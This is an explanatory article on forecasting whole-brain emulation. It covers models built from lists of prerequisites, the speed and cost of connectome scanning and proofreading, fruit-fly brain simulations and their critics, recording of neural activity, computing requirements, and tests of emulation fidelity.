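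He found a somewhat stronger version of the same pattern when the parts had to come one after another. With ten steps in sequence, the yearly chance of success was lower than with a single goal for about the first 50 years, and higher after that. He concluded that allowing for several parts should multiply the estimate for 2036 by between 1 and 2. His central estimate, which also drew on models based on research effort and computing, was about 8%.

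The results differ greatly when a forecaster knows that several parts are still missing. In an appendix, Davidson gave each part an even chance of success in its first year and assumed that people had tried and failed to complete it for 64 years.

| Parts still missing in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

The extra parts matter much less over a century than over 16 years. The table would also look the same if AGI had originally needed a thousand parts and researchers had finished 997 of them. Under strict independence, that record is no evidence about the last three parts, though most people would take it as a sign that they were close. Davidson uses this example to illustrate how aggressive the independence assumption is.

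Uploading is closer to the case in Davidson's appendix than to the main model, because researchers can name several parts that are definitely missing. That supports a low chance of uploading in the near term. But Davidson's percentages don't apply here, because they leave out visible progress, such as faster microscopes. The missing parts also share too many causes to be independent.

### Graphs with alternative routes

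Davidson left alternative routes to future work. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger graph that includes them. The graph covers the paths and enabling technologies for "high-level machine intelligence", which is roughly AI that can do almost all the information-processing work people are paid for.

The graph has seven routes. Five are kinds of AI development, from scaling up deep learning to simulating evolution. The sixth is whole-brain emulation, and the seventh covers methods nobody has proposed yet. A route is complete when both its hardware and its software are ready, so its completion date is the later of the two. The arrival date is the earliest completion date among the seven routes.

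The emulation branch also uses the sum rule, because the neuroscience that turns a scan into a working model comes some time after the scanning technology. Computing power develops in parallel. The branch also needs a simulated or robotic body. It needs public acceptance too, because many people may find the idea disturbing enough to block funding. The graph explicitly includes one of the shared causes, the level of detail required, which affects both the scanner and the computer.

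*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) has a similar structure. In its model, a self-improving AI can come from a new design or from an emulation. The emulation requires three steps, ending with simulation. The new designs again include a catch-all category.

A catch-all gives unknown routes some probability, but any number for it is close to a guess. The MTAIR team counted about six proposed methods in the 65 years since 1956, which suggests a 9% chance of a new one each year. The team itself called this reasoning questionable, and the 9% figure does not account for how long a new method would take to work.

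The routes are not independent either, because they all draw on the same supply of computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that progress and stagnation in deep learning may not have equal and opposite effects on emulation. This seems right, because better AI could speed up neuron tracing, whereas a stall in AI would not stop engineers from building faster microscopes.

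If a forecaster's estimates contain independent errors, taking the earliest of several routes tends to give too early a date, because the route that looks fastest is often the one with the most optimistic error. The opposite happens within a route, where the part that looks slowest is often the one with the most pessimistic error. The MTAIR team noted both biases and did not know which was larger. Merge bias is a separate problem that appears even when every individual estimate is sound.

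As with the routes to AGI that Eth compares, only the emulation branch could lead to uploading, and even on that branch, emulating a generic human brain would count as a success.

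## Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

Scanning and tracing have the longest track record of any stage in the chain. Biologists published a worm's wiring in 1986 and a male fruit fly's in 2026. They sliced, imaged and traced both nervous systems in broadly the same way, so forecasters have real speeds and costs to extrapolate from, but one prominent estimate went out of date within three years.

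### Preparing and imaging the tissue

Technicians pump preserving chemicals, called fixatives, through the brain's blood vessels as the animal dies. They then remove the brain and cut it into pieces small enough for their equipment.

The images must be sharp enough to follow the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide. A synapse is larger, at 200 to 800 nanometres, but the gap between its two cells is only 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually want voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, measuring 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives a slightly looser limit of a few tens of nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything less than about 250 nanometres apart.

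Electron microscopes avoid that limit by using electrons instead of light. Some teams cut the tissue into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one. Others image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or a beam of ions, and image the new surface. Heavy-metal stains make the cell membranes visible.

The result is a greyscale picture of nearly every cell's shape and of the synapses between cells. An emulation may also need molecular information, and the picture contains little of it. Gap junctions, which connect some neurons electrically, are also hard to find in the picture.

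Software can infer some of the missing chemistry from the images. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict which signalling chemical each type of neuron in the male fly releases. But there was so little data for checking the serotonin and octopamine predictions that the paper's recommended labels mark them as unclear.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of improving the microscope's resolution. Researchers infuse a slice of tissue with a gel, loosen the tissue chemically and add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue evenly in all directions. After a 16-fold expansion, a 50-nanometre axon is 800 nanometres wide, which is large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. Researchers can also attach fluorescent antibodies to particular proteins so that the proteins show up in colour in the same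 images.

In 2025 a method called LICONN showed that this works well enough to trace every neuron in a small sample of mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to the best electron microscopy. Its labels distinguished synapses that excite the next cell from those that inhibit it. They also revealed gap junctions, though the example given shows these only between support cells called astrocytes.

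Expansion microscopy reveals only the proteins that researchers choose to label with antibodies, and current methods can label about 20 in one piece of tissue. Uneven swelling can distort the wiring, and nobody has tried the method on anything close to the size of a human brain.

X-rays can image much thicker pieces, which would reduce the slicing. A consortium called SYNAPSE plans to use them to map a whole human brain, but at 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show individual synapses. If it succeeds, the result may well be reported as the first map of an entire human brain, but it would not be detailed enough for emulation.

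### How long a human scan would take

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of these machines, running day and night, would take about four years to image a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain at 10 nanometres, or about 80 microscope-years in total. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times as large, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

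The LICONN team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. Some light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already record voxels about 56 times as fast. Combining their speed with LICONN's resolution would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

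| Method | Tissue per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain | Microscopes needed to finish in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 6.25 mm³ | 190,000 | 19,000 |
| Expansion, LICONN as demonstrated | 1.35 mm³ | 890,000 | 89,000 |
| Expansion, with faster microscopes | 75 mm³ | 16,000 | 1,600 |

Nobody has yet built the system in the last row, because the fast light-sheet microscopes don't resolve enough detail to trace every neuron. The comparison also favours expansion microscopy, since LICONN's voxels are about 26 nanometres deep and the electron microscopes' are 10. With voxels of LICONN's size, electron microscopes would need about 79,000 microscope-years.

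The required resolution affects scanning time almost as much as the choice of microscope does. Doubling a voxel's width in all three directions cuts the number of voxels, and so the scanning time, by a factor of eight. Scanning at 20 nanometres instead of 10 would therefore take 24,000 microscope-years instead of 190,000.

Storage is a smaller problem. Imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data, compared with roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. But researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without harming the tracing. The same compression would reduce the total to about 16 to 22 exabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes), which is several times what a large commercial data centre can store.

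### Tracing and proofreading

Software first aligns neighbouring images, then works out which voxels belong to the same cell. Google's flood-filling networks, for example, start from one point inside a neuron and spread outwards until they reach its edge. The software can make a split error, breaking one neuron into pieces, or a merge error, joining two neurons into one. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so even if mistakes are very rare in any one image, one is likely to interrupt the axon somewhere.

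People then find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. The 40-hour figure comes from one of the hardest types of neuron to proofread, so the average for a whole mouse brain should be lower. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have imaged, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. The original release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

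The male fruit fly map shows how the work divides between imaging, automated tracing and human correction. Berg and colleagues ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image the brain and nerve cord, which together occupy less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. Google's software did the first tracing, according to Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), and teams at Cambridge and at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, corrected it. Twenty-nine proofreaders worked on the map over three years, about 44 person-years in total.

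*Cell* published the connectome of the male fly's central nervous system in September 2026, at the end of what *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes as a decade-long partnership. With about 166,700 neurons, it is the largest whole-brain connectome so far, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026).

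"Complete" here means that the team traced essentially every neuron it could, but many connections are still missing. Software detected 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal. The team could identify the neurons on both sides of only 40.1% of these connections, which leaves about 125 million usable ones. Most of the rest involve small fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. The map may still be good enough to show how types of neuron connect, but an emulation of this particular fly might need the missing connections.

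An earlier map of a female fly's brain, published in 2024, took an estimated 33 person-years of proofreading, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron, compared with 32 for the male, so proofreading time per neuron did not fall between the two maps. But finished maps lag behind advances in tracing software, because proofreaders did most of the work on the male before the newest software appeared in 2025.

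The next whole brain to be mapped will probably be a larval zebrafish's. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one live fish and then scanned the same brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In early 2026, Schons expected the full connectome that year. By September, Januszewski and Jain reported that a preliminary version combining activity and wiring was available, but the fully proofread map was not yet finished.

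Mouse maps are much further from covering a whole brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and proofreaders had finished only about 1,700 of those by late 2025. The US National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

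### The trend in cost per neuron

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on flies and larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut that to about one cent.

Between 1986 and 2025, the cost per neuron halved roughly every five years. Getting from $100 to one cent takes another 13 halvings, so if the trend continued, a human connectome would cost $1 billion around 2095. It would cost $10 billion around 2078. But proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, and starting from that figure moves the $1 billion date to the 2110s.

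These dates are very uncertain. The trend is based on a handful of projects in different animals, and a larval fish's neurons are much easier to trace than a person's. The extrapolation also assumes that the next 13 halvings will come as steadily as the last seven.

To meet the one-cent target, a human map would need software or a different way of labelling neurons to replace nearly all human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues put the wage of an outsourced proofreader at $10 an hour, so one cent pays for 3.6 seconds of work. Even if the whole budget went on proofreading, nobody could look at most neurons for long enough to correct anything, and cheaper or faster proofreaders couldn't make up the difference.

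### How the mouse estimate changed

*Scaling connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome, estimated what it would take to map an entire mouse brain. Imaging would need 20 electron microscopes running for about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the tracing software's errors by hand would take about 100,000 person-years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

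E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation that develops brain-mapping methods, adapted the report's figures and included $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. On those numbers, proofreading was the clear bottleneck, at 86% to 95% of the total cost. Schons recalls that the projection made brain emulation seem absurd to him at the time.

By 2026 he had changed his mind. He wrote that three recent breakthroughs had opened a path to mapping the full mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, he estimated that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each further one in the tens of millions. His estimate for the first includes buying the initial equipment, mainly microscopes, and assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading. Even $300 million would be less than a twentieth of Wellcome's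 lowest estimate.

One of the three breakthroughs is PATHFINDER, a Google system for tracing neurons. It proposes many ways of joining fragments into a neuron, and a second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, scores how plausible each resulting shape is. This lets the system reject many mistakes that a person would otherwise have to find. In tests on high-quality electron microscope images, it increased the amount of tissue proofread per hour 84-fold. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has since made it faster and more accurate by adding synthetic neurons to its training data.

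E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart with a method called PRISM, which uses viruses to deliver genes into a living brain. The genes make each neuron produce its own random combination of marker proteins, which serves as a barcode once researchers stain the proteins. If a slice tears, software can trace an axon across the gap by matching the barcodes on either side.

The third is expansion microscopy. It can read the barcodes, which electron microscopes can't because they don't show colour, and it could lower the cost of imaging by using simpler microscopes. Schons's lowest figure seems to depend on this cheaper imaging. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 leaves $83 million to $250 million, but imaging with electron microscopes would still cost at least $200 million.

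The new estimate is a forecast, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain may not carry over to other kinds of images or to poorly preserved tissue. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work, that is about 3,700 person-years, a small fraction of Wellcome's 100,000 but still far more than mapping the fly brain took.

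Even so, the change shows how forecasters can confuse a prerequisite with the current method of meeting it. A connectome requires accurate tracing. In 2023 the only proven way to get it was to pay people to correct the software, so the cost of their labour looked like the cost of the prerequisite. Extrapolating that cost would have missed methods that removed most of the labour. Wellcome avoided this mistake by presenting the 100,000 person-years as what the work might take with the technology of the time, and it called for a way to reduce that figure.

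Much the same had already happened with the fly. When Janelia began its project, Gerald Rubin, one of its leaders, estimated that tracing every neuron by hand would take 250 people two decades, according to an article reposted in Slashdot's *Google Scientists Unveil the Biggest, Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain*. That is 5,000 person-years, over a hundred times the 44 that proofreaders eventually spent on the male fly.

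With the new methods, labs still have to fix, cut and image the tissue, and once proofreading is fast, imaging becomes the slowest step. Wellcome's plan allowed five years for imaging alone, which is as long as Schons now expects the entire mouse project to take. Better proofreading also doesn't reduce the 190,000 microscope-years needed to scan a human brain. Extrapolating from the mouse, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, or more than a dollar per neuron.

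Barcoding also adds a prerequisite, because neurons have to make the marker proteins while they are alive. A person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying. One of the better viruses for delivering genes through the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. An already preserved brain could not be barcoded this way, so tracing it would still depend on software such as PATHFINDER.

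## From a wiring map to a brain model that runs

A finished connectome cannot run by itself. It contains little information about how strongly and quickly each synapse acts, when each neuron fires, or how all of this changes with experience, so modellers must specify these as well.

### What the wiring leaves out

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a connectome as a table whose entries count the synapses from one neuron to another. The table does not give a synapse's strength, its delay or the total current it passes. It also omits the receiving neuron's electrical resistance, the voltage at which it fires and the concentrations of its dozens of ion channels. With all of these and the full shape of the cell, a modeller could simulate a neuron mechanically.

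Neurons also influence each other through chemicals that spread beyond the synapse, such as neuropeptides. A hungry fly and a full one have nearly the same wiring but respond differently to sugar, partly because of these chemicals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave them out, and that researchers can track them only sparsely in living brains.

Modellers fill the gaps in three main ways. They can give every neuron the same standard values, adjust the unknown values until the network can do one of the real circuit's tasks, or adjust them until the network's activity matches recordings from a living animal. One model of the fly's visual system combined the wiring with training on a motion task. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, it accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different visual stimuli.

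### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Standard values are the simplest choice. Most connectome models start with the same simple neuron, which has a single voltage, v, that rises with incoming signals and leaks back towards a resting level. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and v resets.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used two equations for each of about 127,400 neurons in a female fruit fly's brain:

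dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here g is the input from the neuron's synapses. In the first equation, v moves towards V_rest + g at a speed set by T. In the second, g fades at a speed set by τ. When another neuron fires, g jumps after a short delay. The size of the jump is the number of synapses between the two neurons times W, the effect of one synapse. The jump is positive if the synapses excite the receiving neuron and negative if they inhibit it.

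| Parameter | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Resting voltage, V_rest, and voltage after a spike | −52 mV | Earlier fly studies |
| Threshold for a spike | −45 mV | Earlier fly studies |
| Membrane time constant, T | 20 ms | Resistance times capacitance, from earlier fly studies |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| Fading time of input, τ | 5 ms | Earlier studies |
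| Delay between neurons | 1.8 ms | Earlier studies |
| Number of synapses | Different for each pair | The connectome |
| Excite or inhibit | Different for each neuron | Software's prediction of the signalling chemical |
| Effect of one synapse, W | 0.275 mV | Chosen by the modellers |

A spike that arrives through 100 synapses raises g by 27.5 mV. Because g fades while v is still rising toward it, v peaks only 4.3 mV above rest, about 9 milliseconds later. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so the neuron does not fire. It would fire from rest if about 160 synapses delivered a signal together, or if several spikes arrived close together.

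W is the model's only free parameter, and Mineault says the team found its value by trial and error. Every neuron otherwise follows the same rules, so nearly all the differences between neurons in the model come from the wiring and the predicted chemicals.

### What the fly's wiring can predict

Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched the motor neuron MN9, which helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

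The researchers then tested the model against living flies, using light to activate each of 106 types of neuron and checking whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of those moved the proboscis. Of the 95 types that it predicted would not activate MN9, four still moved the proboscis.

The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but someone who guessed "no" every time would have been right about 92. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues found that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments, or 84% without these 106 types.

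One of the model's successful predictions would have been hard to make by counting synapses. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, the first group activated the grooming neuron strongly and the second did not. Recordings from real flies confirmed this. The difference is probably because the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, though the team had tested that explanation only in the model.

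The model's failures reflect its lack of background activity and neuropeptides. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. Real brains are always active, and the model failed to predict that activating one type of inhibitory neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. It also failed to identify a type called Usnea, which real flies need for feeding. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea neurons need to make neuropeptides, feeding suffered much as it did when they silenced the neurons altogether.

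The test also covered only a very small part of what a fly does. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the exact firing rates to be right, and the model cannot learn. Still, a model with one adjustable number and no training predicted the results of dozens of new experiments, which is good evidence for the 2008 roadmap's hypothesis that builders can reproduce some of a brain's functions from its parts without first understanding the whole.

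### Eon's embodied fly

Philip Shiu, that work's first author, is now head of engineering at Eon Systems. The company connected his model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints, to make the embodied fly it demonstrated in March 2026. A video showed the fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Eon's chief executive posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

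Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turns it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom".
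4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain model signals how fast to walk and when to turn, and a controller that can already produce walking moves the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon's model includes none of them. The team used only a few of the more than a thousand descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The model also includes the visual system, but the company calls the activity there "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour.

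*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, similarly told The Transmitter for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

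Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) show the danger with an absurd example in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the same kind of virtual fly body to the connectome of a worm, which has no legs. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked very realistically.

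This shows that realistic movement is weak evidence for a realistic brain, but the experiment differs from Eon's. Eon says its team set the links between brain and body by hand instead of training them. Brunton and colleagues also say that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they did not test one, and a reviewer asked them to. The most useful missing test is to shuffle the fly's connections, as was done in 2024, and see whether the embodied fly still behaves the same way.

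Shiu largely accepts the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Experiments in the earlier work support the feeding and grooming circuits. The video shows a working connection between a brain model and a body, which any emulation will need, but it adds little new evidence that the brain model is accurate.

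### The demonstrations after the September 2026 fly map

The connectome of the male fly includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now follow signals from the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. Within days of its publication in *Cell*, hobbyists had connected versions of it to the games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, and to a robot. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) also lists projects involving parallel parking and Bitcoin trading.

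Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations but says plainly that nobody has uploaded a fly. He gives several reasons:

- Most of those whose code he could find don't show a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber player's creator said that it had learned one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.
- Some projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, or train the connectome's own connection strengths. The training can then do the work, which makes the fly's wiring "beside the point".
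- The wiring supplies only some of what a simulation needs. Modellers guess many of the other values or copy them from earlier studies.

In Mineault's view, getting an unaltered connectome to sense and act in a full loop is still a research problem. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that comes closer than most. It simulates all 166,700 neurons, takes visual input from a webcam, and drives the legs of a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the simulated nervous system. The simulation uses the 2024 model's parameters for every neuron, so it has the same gaps as that model.

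Researchers have also begun to test whether the fly's wiring is better than a scrambled version at tasks no fly performs. Popular AI reports that the fly's wiring beat rewired networks on two artificial cognitive tasks in one study, while another found no consistent advantage on a data-sorting task called hashing. Such results could interest AI developers, but they provide little evidence about emulation, because a network can be useful without behaving like the animal it came from.

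### Recording living brains

The remaining way to fill the gaps is to record neurons' activity and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. Ideally, researchers would record every spike from every neuron, but when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2025, no method had recorded even 90% of them in any animal.

Each recording method has a drawback. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but the best probes reach only several thousand neurons, and inserting them damages tissue. Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. It can follow about a million neurons near the surface of a mouse's brain, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike. Voltage imaging is fast enough to show single spikes, but has reached only tens of thousands of neurons.

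In August 2026, MIT engineers announced a microscope that images electrical activity across a zebrafish's brain, according to WebWire's *High-speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across the brain*. Fish larvae are unusually easy to image because they are small and transparent, but most neurons in mammals lie too deep for such microscopes to reach.

The best optical recordings measure about a million cells 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, or 700 times as many, and that a human brain would take 17.2 trillion, or 860,000 times as many.

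Recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling speed, grew about 100-fold between 2008 and 2025. If that pace continued, researchers could record a whole mouse brain around 2050 and a whole human brain around 2075. Even these dates may be optimistic, because faster cameras don't solve the problem of imaging through opaque tissue. If a human emulation needed a recording of every neuron, recording could easily be the bottleneck.

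A working brain model will need recordings of neural activity unless researchers can learn from small animals how to infer what neurons do from their structure. It therefore requires either a recording technology far beyond today's or a way to make that inference, which nobody has yet.

### A fish with both activity and wiring

To learn how structure relates to activity, researchers need to measure both in the same animal. The best example is the larval zebrafish from the Harvard, Janelia and Google project. The team fixed the six-day-old fish's head in place and showed it moving patterns. Electrical signals from its tail controlled the patterns, so they moved as if the fish were swimming through them. A microscope recorded calcium activity in 71,721 neurons for two hours.

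*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned the recording into a public test. A model receives either a few seconds or a few minutes of activity, predicts the next half minute for each neuron, and is scored on its average error. The test also holds out all the data from one of the nine types of visual scene, to measure how well models predict activity in a situation they were not trained on.

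Most of the first models did better than simple guesses, such as repeating each neuron's recent average, but left much room for improvement. The best model overall worked directly on the three-dimensional video. Models that used only a list of each neuron's activity seemed to make little use of other neurons' activity when predicting each neuron. None of the first models used the wiring, which was not yet available.

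The recording captures only one frame every 0.9 seconds, and a neuron can fire many times between frames. A model could therefore predict these measurements perfectly and still get the timing of every spike wrong.

The wiring is now partly available. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a draft map of about 140,000 neurons, roughly twice as many as in the recording, and matches the recorded cells to it one by one. The map also covers sense organs and connections to muscles. Google Research's *Open datasets* calls it the first complete connectome of a vertebrate. Proofreading should take about 35 person-years in all. Outside researchers can request the current draft but must agree not to submit papers based on it before December 2027.

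*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested modelling methods on a simulated zebrafish, where the researchers already knew the mechanism that produced the neural activity. A model could predict the activity well without finding that mechanism. Methods that started from the wiring diagram worked out more of it, which suggests that wiring data could help in modelling real brains. The simulated fish has only a simplified circuit for responding to what it sees, so a real brain may be harder to model.

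Recording neurons' activity often isn't enough to show which neurons drive which. If two neurons always fire together, one may drive the other or a third may drive both. Researchers can tell these cases apart by switching one neuron on or off with light and seeing how the other responds. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect emulation to need many such experiments as well as recordings.

### How much computing a brain needs

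Computing power does not limit fly models. *Fly Rig Anatomy* reports simulating the fly's whole nervous system at 1.46 times real speed on one consumer graphics card.

The memory and computing needed to simulate a human brain depend mainly on how detailed each model neuron has to be. Schons estimates that a fairly simple model neuron takes 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and one to ten million operations a second. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to between 86 terabytes and 8.6 petabytes of memory, and roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second. Dividing each neuron into many compartments to follow signals through its branches would take about 100 times as much computing. For finer detail, the 2008 roadmap estimates 10^30 operations a second for a model that tracks how molecular complexes are distributed inside cells, and 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. The latter is at least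 10^25 times the figure for simple neurons.

For the simplest brain models, memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic. The Fudan model's average of 600 synapses per neuron was five to ten times too low, according to Schons. At 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron, a human brain would have about 260 to 520 trillion synapses. Storing only each synapse's strength, at four bytes, would take 1 to 2 petabytes. Nvidia's H100, a GPU (a chip that does many calculations at once) widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the strengths would fill about 13,000 to 26,000 H100s.

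Moving the data is the other problem. When a neuron fires, the computer has to look up thousands of synapses and do very little arithmetic for each. An H100 can do about 80 basic calculations in the time it takes to fetch one four-byte number from its main memory, so it would be idle most of the time. Many of the target neurons would also be on other chips, and signals between chips are even slower.

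The 2024 Fudan simulation shows how large the slowdown can be. The team used 14,000 GPUs to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, and the model ran at 1/120 of real-time speed, so five minutes of brain activity would have taken about ten hours. The team had to reduce the number of synapses to achieve even that speed.

Current estimates for a human emulation with simple neurons range from 10,000 to 40,000 high-end GPUs, and Schons puts it at about 20,000. At $2 per GPU per hour, running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The more hopeful estimates assume the emulation would run in real time or faster, which nobody has come close to demonstrating at this scale. Schons expects the same delays from moving data with his 20,000 GPUs.

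AI companies already operate data centres with more than 100,000 such chips. If simple neuron models are good enough, the hardware for a human emulation more or less exists, but engineers still have to make the emulation run efficiently on it. If emulation needs 100 times as much computing, it would take one to four million chips. If it has to simulate individual molecules, no foreseeable computer would be enough. The uncertainty about computing is therefore mostly uncertainty about how much biological detail an emulation needs.

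### How to test an emulation

The field has no agreed test of whether an emulation is faithful. A good test would have to rule out models that, like the worm-driven fly, produce the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism.

A brain model should at least predict neural activity that the modellers did not use to build it. Zanichelli and colleagues also want to test how the model behaves in a body and how it responds to deliberate interference. If silencing a certain neuron makes the real animal stop eating, silencing the same neuron in the model should have the same effect. A model that has only learned to imitate the animal's ordinary behaviour is less likely to pass this kind of test. Every test should also include a version of the model with scrambled wiring, to check whether the result depends on the connectome.

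Sandberg and Bostrom's noise standard suggests a practical test: the model should differ from the original animal no more than the animal differs from itself on repeated trials. An emulation of a particular animal should also resemble that animal more than it resembles others of the same species, since otherwise it may only be a good model of the species in general.

Scanning makes the second comparison difficult because it destroys the original. Researchers can compare the emulation only with what they recorded beforehand. They have to run any later experiment on other flies, which can show that the emulation behaves like a fly but not that it behaves like the one they scanned. The best solution is probably Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to teach the animal something unusual before the scan, then test whether the emulation knows it.

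### Why frozen models can pass only short tests

That test checks whether an emulation remembers. Every large model described here would fail a test of whether it can learn, because its connections stay fixed while it runs.

Real synapses change on several timescales. Some grow stronger or weaker within a fraction of a second of use and recover within seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours, and neurons form new synapses and lose old ones over days to weeks. A model with frozen synapses might respond much as the original brain would for a few seconds, perhaps a few minutes, before changes in the original made their responses differ. Such an emulation of a person might recall childhood but could not form lasting new memories.

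A 30-second test like ZAPBench's barely addresses this problem. Passing it would be real progress, but would not show that a model could stand in for an animal for a day.

Adding plasticity means finding the rules by which each type of synapse changes, but a connectome shows every synapse at only one moment. The microscopes that can image every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot scan the same brain before and after it learns. They can study living neurons in a dish, but those may not change as they would in a brain. Small errors in the rules could also build up, gradually turning an emulation that started out very like a particular person into someone else.

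Researchers have made some progress on single circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 *Nature* study, led by Columbia University, that combined the wiring of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. It covers one circuit that helps the fish process sensory signals. A human emulation would need a model of learning like this for the whole brain.

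## Forecasts built from lists of prerequisites

The first forecasts of this kind dated only one prerequisite, computing power. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated decades of data on computer prices to estimate when someone could afford to run a human brain model in real time. The answer depends on how much biological detail the model needs, so they gave dates for each level of detail.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
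|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
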